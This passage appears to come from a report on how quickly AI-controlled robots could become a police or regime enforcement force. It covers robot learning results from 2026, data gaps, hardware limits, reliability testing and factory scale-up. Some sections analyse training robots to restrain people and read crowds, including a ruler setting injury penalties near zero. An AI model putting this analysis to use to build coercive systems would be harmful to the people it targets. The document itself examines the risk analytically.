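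Suppose the real floor is equally likely to have low, medium or high friction. A fast policy scores 10 on medium friction but falls over on the other two floors and scores 1 on each. A policy that takes shorter steps scores 7 on all three. The fast policy averages 4 and the short-step policy averages 7, so training selects the short-step policy. The robot is somewhat slower, but it can handle the real floor without anyone having measured its friction.

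Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that under mild conditions a policy trained this way can succeed without any training data from the real world. Their simulator has adjustable parameters for unknown quantities such as friction, and they assume that one combination of values matches reality. They also find that memory is important. A policy that remembers the past second can infer from a slipping foot that the floor is wet, and adjust. Experiments in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had already shown that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and did better on a real robot than those without it.

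### From noisy sensors to four minutes of training

The method is older than modern AI. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* credits what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer to a team that added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995. Rodney Brooks, who now doubts that humanoids will soon learn dexterity, described many of the method's difficulties in 1992.

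In 2018, OpenAI used large amounts of computing power to collect about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, and with it trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. In 2019, it trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble needed 15 turns, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles. A conventional program chose the turns, so the practice was only for learning to move the fingers.

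Walking took much less computation to learn. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on a single graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on a real robot. Rudin and colleagues aimed for fast training, and they note that other techniques would make the walking more robust.

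People still had to decide what to reward, which is hard because a robot that earns points only for speed may learn to throw itself forward and fall. In 2023, researchers at Nvidia and several universities built Eureka, which had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function as code and revise it based on the training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the language model choose how widely to vary the simulation's physics, and used the result to train a real four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. Both systems used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

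### Why hands are harder than legs

In a *Science Robotics* editorial, "Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year 'Data Gap'", Goldberg (2025) writes that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects.

A walking robot deals mainly with its own body, which the manufacturer can weigh and measure. It touches the world at a few points, usually on hard ground. If a foot slides a centimetre, the next step can correct the error. A hand touches an object at many points that keep changing. The object bends slightly under pressure, and the friction between it and the fingers depends on microscopic roughness. Goldberg says these effects are extremely difficult to measure and model, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

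Domain randomisation helps when engineers have the right equations but don't know the numbers to put in them. For example, they can simulate a wooden block with a hundred different values for its friction. A wet T-shirt is harder to simulate because it can fold in countless ways and sticks to itself. If a simulator leaves some of this behaviour out, it will be wrong whatever values engineers try. OpenAI's robot hand succeeded with a rigid cube of known size, which is an easier kind of object to simulate.

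A person who resists is even harder to simulate because they choose how to move, and no friction setting can reproduce someone going limp and then suddenly twisting free.

### What robots had learned by the end of 2026

Because contact is so hard to simulate, developers have mostly taught robots to handle objects by having them imitate recordings of real movements. This work has mainly produced robot foundation models, which are large models trained on many tasks, and often many robots, that others can adapt to new jobs. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google built the first one in 2023 by training a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version of Google's model could issue only one to three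 commands a second.

The clearest evidence on how much data such models need comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Its researchers collected over 100,000 hours of data from people carrying handheld grippers that recorded their movements. To test how performance depended on the amount of data, they used up to 20,000 of those hours, followed by further training on robots. The test tasks were storing shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas in rooms new to the robot. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without any gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only six percentage points.

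The same model then learned four new jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, from an average of under ten hours of data per job. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for an older model, π0.5. Each job had only ten trials, so one lucky attempt would raise the score for that job by ten points, but the gap between the two models is too large to dismiss.

π0.5 comes from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up. In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, presented its successor. According to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, π0.7 could fold T-shirts with a type of arm on which the company had recorded no laundry folding at all. If skills carry over from one body to another like this, a government could change its robot's hardware without collecting all its data again, and the software and hardware stages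 of the lag could overlap more.

Other teams have returned to reinforcement learning, replacing hand-written physics with a world model, which learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), feedback from a world model raised success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success was lowest, at 48.9%, on pushing a T-shaped block into position, which depends heavily on friction. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning on real robots could improve precise movements with a few hours of data.

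| System | Test on real robots | Success | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) | Four tidying and packing tasks in unfamiliar rooms | 75% | Imitation, with 20,000 hours of gripper recordings |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* (September 2026) | Four tasks, including pushing a block | 75.1% | Reinforcement learning with a world model |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) (October 2026) | Four tasks, including unscrewing a cap | 78.8% | A world model that also produces the robot's actions |
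| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 16 tasks with two arms | 41.2% | General-purpose language model |

The tasks differ too much to rank these scores against each other. For example, π0.5 scored 40% on Xiaomi's new jobs, but 61.4% and 65.0% in the two tests below them in the table.

The last row shows the biggest surprise of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and people soon found that it could steer a robot arm directly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that when XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tested the model on 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each, it succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, its successor succeeded 41.2% of the time. The successor also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

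Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across many benchmarks. On its index, the best system improved more than ninefold in the three months to November, after improving 2.4-fold in the year before. Playground calculates that within a year, at this pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. This projection extrapolates from a single quarter in which two unusually good models came out, and Playground says that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Still, forecasts of robot software made before September 2026 now look too slow.

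Astra's main weakness is speed. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that each decision took 18.56 seconds, and that putting pens in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. Someone running at five metres a second would get about 90 metres away during one decision. Astra was also imprecise. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

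One way to avoid the delay is to have the language model plan and faster software carry out the movements. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) describes HomeBody, a system from researchers at Caltech and Stanford that works this way. The language model, GPT-6 Astra, looks around a kitchen, remembers where things are and chooses ready-made skills for a humanoid robot to perform. The robot threw away cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer, but slowly enough that the team sped up the videos. This approach works when a pause between movements does no harm, as in a kitchen. In a struggle, the faster software would have to make most of the decisions itself.

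Astra also bears on Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot. Many press reports, including 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), say that Astra had no special robot training, which would strongly support Binder. But Vedder, who works in the field and was one of π0.7's many authors, writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI trained Astra on first-person video of people and on teleoperation data. If he is right, Astra shows that robot data and general ability work well together, which is weaker than the claim that general ability is enough.

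### The data gap and the replies to it

Goldberg takes his estimate of a 100,000-year gap from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. It compares the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models with the largest set of robot data Goldberg knew of in August 2025, which amounted to about one year. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He means this partly as a provocation, since he expects such robots eventually.

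He also doesn't think videos will fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it of people using their hands, but nobody can yet recover exact finger movements from flat images. He proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable, and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels, but parcel sorting teaches a robot little about other tasks.

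Xiaomi's results suggest that the data gap is smaller than it sounds. Robots' models start with what they learned from text and images, so they don't have to learn everything from robot data. Xiaomi's model needed 20,000 hours of data, or 2.3 years, to reach 75% success on four household tasks. The gap matters more for reliability. If each further doubling of the data still added six points, which is optimistic, the model would need 320,000 hours to reach 99%. Even then, a robot would fail once in a hundred attempts and still need a lot of human help.

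Data collection is also speeding up. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to about 11 years, roughly ten times the largest dataset Goldberg had mentioned a year earlier, although people recorded them using handheld grippers, without a robot. At ten dollars an hour, 100,000 years of such recordings would cost about $9 billion and employ some 440,000 people full time for a year. A large government could pay for that, but it would have to find enough different tasks for these people, because the thousandth recording of someone folding a towel adds little.

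Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) suggests a way for robots to collect their own training data. The company says its model, Dream-1, can control two-armed robots it wasn't trained on, for as little as $3 an hour. Robots would then be useful as soon as they were bought, and would record new data as they worked. That would solve the problem that nobody buys robots until they are useful, and nobody can make them useful without data. The claim comes from the company itself, which made it on the day it announced $90 million in funding.

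Vedder agrees that the field is "science rich and data poor", but thinks imitation will never make robots reliable enough, however much data they have, just as it failed to stop language models from confidently making things up. He expects the solution to be reinforcement learning in conventional simulators rebuilt from real scenes. Goldberg considers accurately simulating how robots handle objects a grand challenge. They therefore disagree about whether better simulators are a few years away or much further. A great many AI researchers might make a difference to that kind of problem.

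### What a million AI researchers could and could not speed up

Nearly everything that happens on a computer could go faster. AI already writes reward functions, and Astra has begun to build simulators. One researcher gave Astra recordings of a real robot from several cameras. 机器之心 reports that Astra worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene and estimated the physical properties, producing a simulation in which the robot could replay its movements. Xiaomi used an AI model to label its 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. Human labellers working at the speed of the recordings would have needed about fifty person-years.

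AI could also get more out of existing data. 数智前线 reports that when Astra checked the movements proposed by a smaller robot model, success rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new data or retraining. In another experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, Astra was given a video of a person doing a new task and copied the task at the first attempt. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this kind of quick learning. A model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid and may take only its own notes and code into ten new scenes.

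However much computing is available, robots still need real contact to measure how materials behave and to test the finished policy. Without those measurements, the simulator will precisely model physics that don't match the real world. The worst gap is in data on touch, which researchers have only begun to fill. *T-Rex*, by Niu, Liu and colleagues, presents a touch-rich dataset of 100 hours, a thousandth of what Xiaomi has without focusing on touch.

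Testing is slow when failures must be rare. If a robot completes n trials without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it seriously fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a serious failure. XDOF runs 480 trials a day on six workstations, so it would need about two months, and it might have to start again after each major software change. With 600 workstations, it would need less than a day.

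For handling objects, then, the need for real contact limits progress mainly through the number of robots available, and money can buy more. In the bottleneck formula, p looks high for this kind of software. It seems reasonable to guess that robots will handle most ordinary objects about as well as people do a few years after AGI, and given the progress since September, it could happen sooner.

### Holding a person who struggles

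The tests above used objects. To teach a robot to restrain someone, engineers could simulate the person as well and train two policies against each other, one to hold on and one to break free. AlphaZero mastered chess in a similar way, but a chess simulator is exact. A simulated person can only do what its designers thought to include, so the robot could become very good at restraining people in simulations where they never bite or faint and nobody else pulls at the robot's arm.

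The recordings needed to correct the simulation are scarce, but police could collect some during their own training. If 1,000 recruits each wore sensors for 100 hours while practising holds on one another, their recordings would match Xiaomi's collection in size. However, training partners cooperate and stop when something hurts. Suspects who are drunk, terrified or struggling to breathe behave differently, and officers most often injure people in those encounters.

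A police force also could not run 30,000 test arrests as easily as XDOF tests robots on ropes and T-shirts. Few people would volunteer to test an early version of the robot, and those who did would not fight as if their lives depended on it. A regime could force prisoners to take part, but it would still need people of different ages, sizes and states of health.

Even with good data, the randomisation objective can favour a robot that causes rare disasters, because it maximises an average. Suppose a robot that restrains people quickly earns 10 points for each of 99 people, but kills the hundredth, who has a weak heart, and loses 500 points, for an average of 4.9. A gentler robot earns 4 points with everyone and harms nobody, yet training would select the quick one. If the penalty for a death were 1,000 points, the quick robot's average would fall below zero and training would select the gentler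 one. Engineers can also train for the worst case, which usually makes a robot more hesitant, but with either method somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise an injury.

A democratic police force would have to set a high penalty for injuring people in the simulation, and would need an accurate model of when a shoulder dislocates or a person stops breathing. A ruler who did not care about injuries could set the penalty near zero and skip most of that work. The shortage of data therefore delays robots that can make safe arrests much more than robots that can only pin people down.

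### Reading a crowd

Judging whether a crowd is about to scatter, surge or turn violent does not depend on touch, so Goldberg's main obstacle does not apply, and blurry video is good enough. General-purpose models already contain a lot of information about how people behave.

Engineers lack evidence about what causes crowds to behave as they do. Footage shows what a crowd did after the police advanced, but not what it would have done if they had waited. Engineers could simulate thousands of protesters and randomise how many are willing to fight and how fast fear spreads, but nobody knows the right range for either. If they assume that people run from gunfire, robots trained in the simulation will learn that shooting clears the street, but in Bangladesh, weeks of shootings by the security forces did not keep people at home. Protesters would also change their behaviour once they learned how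 the robots reacted.

A ruler could manage for some time without robots that can read a crowd, because one trusted officer watching video can do it for a thousand machines. An officer cannot restrain people remotely in the same way, because holding a person requires reacting within a fraction of a second. Each robot sent to make arrests therefore needs that skill on board.

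## Whether AI could speed up motors, batteries and materials

A robot that has learned to restrain someone also needs a strong enough arm, a battery that lasts and joints that survive months of rough work. AI could greatly speed up the design of these parts, but materials still take time to bake, age and wear out. How long that would delay a robot force depends largely on whether the robots need new materials or only better designs.

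### Strength, heat and wear

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. Robot makers therefore put a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for torque, between the motor and the joint.

A designer who wants more torque can fit a bigger motor, but then the other joints have to carry its weight. Sending more current through the same motor adds no weight, but heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat. A higher gear ratio is another option, but *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) explains that it adds friction and multiplies the motor's effective inertia at the joint by the square of the ratio. At 100 to 1, the effective inertia is 10,000 times as large. An arm with more effective inertia hits harder when it bumps into someone and gives way less when they push back.

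Peak strength overstates what a robot can sustain, because its motors heat up. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm built at KAIST, a South Korean university, whose upper-arm motors can produce 180 newton-metres of torque for 26 seconds but only 56 for half an hour. Similarly, the American robot maker Boston Dynamics says on its product page *Atlas* that its humanoid can lift 50 kg for a moment but only 30 kg repeatedly. Motors can sustain even less in hot weather. A motor that must stay below 80°C can shed only two-thirds as much heat on a 40°C day as on a 20°C day, which cuts the torque it can sustain by about 18%.

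Even so, the KAIST arm suggests that strength is no longer the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues based their targets on measurements of men, at a level that only about one man in six exceeds. The arm beat the force target at six of its seven joints and fell less than 1% short at the seventh. It moved a 20 kg weight for a minute and a 5 kg weight for 25 minutes, and struck nails 70 times with a hammer without visible damage. It weighs 8.9 kg, compared with an estimated 12.3 kg for the equivalent parts of a human arm.

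These tests lasted minutes rather than months. While the researchers ran in the gears, friction fell but backlash, the play between the teeth, increased. Wear increases backlash, which makes it harder to position a hand precisely.

The KAIST arm also ends at the wrist, so it leaves out the hand, the hardest part to build. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's previous humanoid worked for over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment at a car plant, and its forearm failed more often than any other part. The forearm has to move the wrist in three directions and shed heat in a very small space. Touch sensors would add more wiring to that space and would have to survive scrapes and blows to the fingers.

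### How long a battery lasts

*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a 2025 review, calls batteries one of the main hardware limits on humanoids. Running time is simple to calculate:

running time = battery energy / average power

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the battery in the company's current robot, Figure 03, holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours, so the robot uses an average of 2,300 / 5 = 460 watts. If struggling with people and carrying them doubled that to 920 watts, the battery would last two and a half hours. ChoZan's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* reports that heavy lifting halves Atlas's battery life, from four hours in normal use to two.

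A ten-hour shift at 460 watts would take 4.6 kilowatt-hours, or two of Figure's batteries. But the battery has to fit inside the torso and deliver sudden bursts of power to dozens of motors (Hawkins, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Batteries*). Huang (2026), in *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots*, reports that car battery technology would need significant upgrades, and that small, customised orders make it hard to spread the cost.

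Better control can make a robot's battery last slightly longer. In a computer model, making a two-legged robot's hips rise and fall like a person's cut its walking energy by about 14% (Nandi, 2026, *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%*). The gain in running time would be smaller, because motors use only part of the power. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* list a 564 watt-hour battery that runs its robot dog for about 90 minutes in use, or 180 minutes with the motors off. Spot therefore draws about 376 watts in use and 188 watts with the motors off, so the motors account for the other 188 watts. Cutting the motors' share by 14% would add only about seven minutes of use.

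Swapping batteries helps much more. Atlas can change its own in under three minutes, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*, and Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) describes a Samsung robot that also swaps its own. Figure's battery charges at up to 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. One charger could keep about four robots supplied. With enough spare batteries, a government could keep robots guarding a building or roadblock around the clock without new battery chemistry. A robot searching for people far from a charger would still have to turn back after a few hours.

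### From a predicted crystal to a working part

New materials could improve motors and batteries. A motor with 10% stronger magnets would need about 9% less current for the same torque, and so would produce about 17% less heat. A battery that stored more energy per kilogram could run a robot for longer without making it heavier. AI can now propose candidate materials extremely quickly, but much work remains before a candidate becomes a usable part.

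Suppose an AI proposes a solid electrolyte, a material that would replace the flammable liquid inside a battery. A laboratory has to find a recipe that produces it, then check that the powder is the predicted compound and conducts well. Next, engineers have to make it by the tonne instead of by the gram, without cracks or impurities, and build cells from it. Finally, they have to charge and discharge those cells repeatedly to find out how long the cells last. At five hours of use and 70 minutes of charging per cycle, 1,000 cycles take about eight and a half months.

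The durations below are invented to show how the steps add up.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 12 | 1 | Computing |
| Synthesis | 12 | 3 | Heating and failed recipes |
| Measurement | 6 | 2 | Preparing and testing samples |
| Scale-up | 24 | 12 | Building and correcting a production line |
| Qualification | 18 | 12 | Ageing and repeated charging |
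| Total | 72 | 30 | |

AI makes this project 2.4 times as fast. Making prediction instantaneous would save only one more month.

Google DeepMind's GNoME shows how far prediction is ahead of the other steps. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that are stable, meaning that calculations predict they would not break down into other compounds. The accompanying paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), reports that researchers elsewhere had already made 736 of the stable crystals. That is about one in 500, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

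The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri, in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined GNoME's claims and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A robot maker cares mainly about usefulness, and stability alone doesn't make a crystal a good magnet or electrolyte.

### What the automated laboratories achieved

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to speed up synthesis and measurement. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes chose what to try and revised its choices after failures. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. Of the 353 recipes it tested,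 30% worked.

The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the X-ray evidence and concluded that none was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered crystals. In a disordered crystal, several elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. X-ray data are sometimes not enough to distinguish the two, and A-Lab's automated analysis often gave the wrong answer.

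In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-examined 40 reported successes, confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The two groups still judge success differently, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but checking the results took people much longer. The correction took two years and two months to appear, according to *jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on automated science.

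Similar mistakes have continued. Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as proof that its MatterGen model could predict new materials. Juelsholt showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and in the model's training data.

A-Lab was still useful, because a machine that can find recipes for known compounds could help improve existing batteries. At its 2023 pace, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to try all of GNoME's stable crystals, but a thousand running in parallel would need less than four months. But more laboratories would not make each reaction faster, and slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab clearly failed to make. It kept samples hot for only four hours, and Szymanski and colleagues later made two more of the targets by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them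 further.

Newer laboratories can handle more difficult materials. A-Lab worked in open air, so it could not make anything that reacts with oxygen or moisture. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes using a language model to reason about experiments on air-sensitive lithium compounds that conduct ions, the kind of material a solid-state battery needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that language models reduce the amount of special software such laboratories need, but a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. AGI would probably make fewer of these mistakes than the models of 2026, and might do much of the checking that A-Lab left to people.

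### Better designs from known materials

Robot makers improved their machines considerably in 2025 and 2026 without these discoveries. Figure says it raised the energy density of its batteries by 94% over three generations. It designed many parts to do more than one job; the battery's case, for example, also helps hold up the torso. Kim and colleagues used a linkage in the elbow that gives more torque when the arm is bent and more speed when it is straight.

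AI is well suited to this kind of design work because software can compare thousands of shapes before anyone makes a part. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) used computer optimisation to design a motor and gearbox together for a jumping robot. The unit can sustain 37.4 newton-metres of torque per kilogram, about 68% more than a widely used commercial one. But the robot's predicted jump rose by only about 8%, from 0.93 to 1.01 metres. A large improvement in one part of a robot may make little difference until other parts improve too.

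Safety work adds time even when the materials are familiar. Figure needed a year of modelling and physical tests to make a battery that would not emit external flames if a single cell caught fire. No safety standard for humanoid batteries existed, so the company also had to help a testing laboratory develop one, with 23 main tests. AI could reduce the number of test fires by modelling heat better. A ruler could skip certification, but would still want to know that the robots would not catch fire.

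### Testing time that robots can share

Like trials of control software, some hardware tests go faster with more robots. If a robot's failure rate is constant and its mean time between failures is M hours, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is:

P(no failure) = e^(−t/M)

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's mean time between failures (M) is at least 1,000 hours, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a robot with an M of 1,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That takes t = 1,000 × ln 20, or about 3,000 hours. One robot would have to run continuously for four months, but 100 robots could do it in 30 hours. If one of them failed, the total would rise to about 4,700 robot-hours.

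Even without a failure, Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW would have shown only that M was above about 420 hours, and the forearm did fail. If M were 420 hours, a force with 100,000 robots on duty would have about 240 breakdowns an hour.

If robots were easy to repair, the ruler would still depend on technicians, but on far fewer than if whole robots spent a week in the workshop. The Decoder reports that any of Atlas's limbs can come off and go back on in under five minutes. If every breakdown needed only a new limb, 20 people working at any one time could keep up with the swaps. If each damaged limb then took four hours to repair, another 960 people would have to be repairing limbs at any one time.

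### Testing time that nobody can share

Gears and bearings become more likely to fail as they wear, but the formula assumes that an old robot is no more likely to fail than a new one. Suppose every knee wears out after 5,000 hours. A hundred new robots would easily pass the 30-hour test, but all of them would break down after 208 days of continuous running. Testers would have to run at least one robot for that long to see the knees fail, even if they ran a thousand robots at once.

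Engineers can shorten the test by making it harsher. By a common rule, the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts the bearing's life to an eighth. The 208-day test would then take 26 days. If the design needed three rounds of testing, they would take less than three months in total instead of 21.

Testing a part under a heavier load saves time only if the part wears out in the same way as it would in normal use. Too much load might overheat the grease, or crack a gear tooth that would otherwise have worn down slowly. Engineers would then fix a problem that robots on patrol would not have. They can also measure wear after a few hundred hours and extrapolate, but wear often speeds up towards the end of a part's life. AI could improve both methods by learning from many worn parts, but those parts would have to be worn out first.

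A ruler could send robots out before the full test is finished. A robot patrolling eight hours a day would take 625 days to reach 5,000 hours. Test robots that started on the same day and ran continuously would reach that total about 14 months earlier, which might leave enough time to design and make new knees. A government in a hurry could risk having to replace every knee in its fleet, though an ordinary business might not.

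### Whether today's bodies are good enough

All this matters less if, as Binder argues, robots already have adequate bodies and lack only good control. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. An AI with enough skill and patience should be able to do as much with a modern robot hand.

Good control can make up for some weaknesses in hardware. Holding a 20 kg load 80 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 157 newton-metres of torque, ignoring the weight of the arm. The KAIST motors could produce that for roughly 34 seconds before overheating. A skilled robot would pull the load closer, as a furniture mover does. At 40 centimetres, the torque would halve, the heat would fall to a quarter and the motors could hold the load for more than two minutes. The gears would also be under less strain.

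The prostheses are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who uses a hook can feel the cable pull against their shoulder, often has a natural hand on the other side, and mostly handles objects that stay still. Handcuffing someone who is struggling requires constantly adjusting pressure, and the robot's own hands may block its view of where it is gripping. Better software cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up, though it could make more use of the forces a robot already measures at its joints.

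Binder is therefore probably right about arms, legs and batteries for work near a base, where better designs and plenty of spare parts could help a lot. One to three years after AGI seems a reasonable guess for when a ruler who accepted frequent breakdowns could have a usable robot body, and robot makers may finish much of the work on it before AGI arrives. Hands that can safely control a struggling person could take longer, particularly if they need a new kind of touch sensor that survives being bitten, scraped and soaked. Until then, a robot that corners a suspect might still need a police officer to put on the handcuffs.

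## How fast factories could turn out robots

Once engineers have a robot body good enough for police work, factories still have to build it by the hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, so that buyers would take almost any number. It assumed that humans would manage and staff the factories. It mostly left out robots that help build robots, and it did not model what a superintelligent planner might achieve. The estimates show roughly what existing industry could do with plenty of money, and AI could make output grow faster.

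### What factories make today

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Epoch AI trusts the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids, because companies already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. The cheapest four-legged models now cost about $1,600. Production of humanoids has grown from almost nothing, and most buyers have wanted them for research or publicity.

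So far the humanoid trend has held. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports shipments of about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and a projection of 60,000 for the whole year. That would be 3.75 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025, or a doubling about every six months. The article's projection of 500,000 for 2030 implies that the doubling time will lengthen to about 16 months.

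These counts depend on what qualifies as a humanoid, and a child-sized robot would not be much use for arresting adults. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. TechNode's total of 19,100 must leave out most of UBTECH's small robots, since AgiBot and Unitree account for 14,300 of it.

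It is also unclear how many of these robots do useful work. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts entertainment, performance, research and data production at over 60%. Both figures can be right only if "commercial" includes many robots used for paid performances. Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the next test is whether robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Private investors may hold back until they know, but a government that wanted a robot police force could order one anyway.

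### How fast production grew in wartime

Epoch AI estimated the effect of a sudden rush of orders by comparing how quickly annual output grew before and after earlier shocks, mostly wars. US fighter plane production had been growing 1.25-fold a year, then grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, so the yearly multiplier became 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier rose from 1.32 to 1.91, making it about 1.4 times as large. Epoch AI uses these two ratios as the ends of its range.

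Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the wartime ratios of 1.4 and 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold, so output would double roughly every five to seven months. For humanoids, Epoch AI assumes that growth first slows and that the rush of orders comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 a year. With the same ratios, annual output would then reach 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

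Other cases fall outside the range. US production of synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Growth in world output of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine rose much less, from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. Robots that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and few governments would do that in peacetime.

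### Factories and gears

Epoch AI then checked these growth rates against the time it takes to build a factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Epoch AI expects that a robot factory with unlimited funding would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An American company could save time by converting a car plant, which takes six to ten months.

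Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That estimate rests largely on one American robot maker's plans, but UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, which opened in September 2026, has a similar planned output for its floor space. It is planned to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 14,000 square metres, or about 0.07 per square foot, compared with the 0.09 that Epoch AI assumed.

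Gasgoo reports that the Liuzhou line finishes a robot every ten minutes. At that speed, making 10,000 robots takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of single day shifts. If the line never stopped, it could make over 50,000 a year. Twenty such factories on single shifts, or four running around the clock, could make 200,000 humanoids a year, enough for a large police force. Robots in the factory already unstack, load and carry goods alongside human staff. This is a small start on robots building robots, though these tasks are much easier than assembling a robot's knee.

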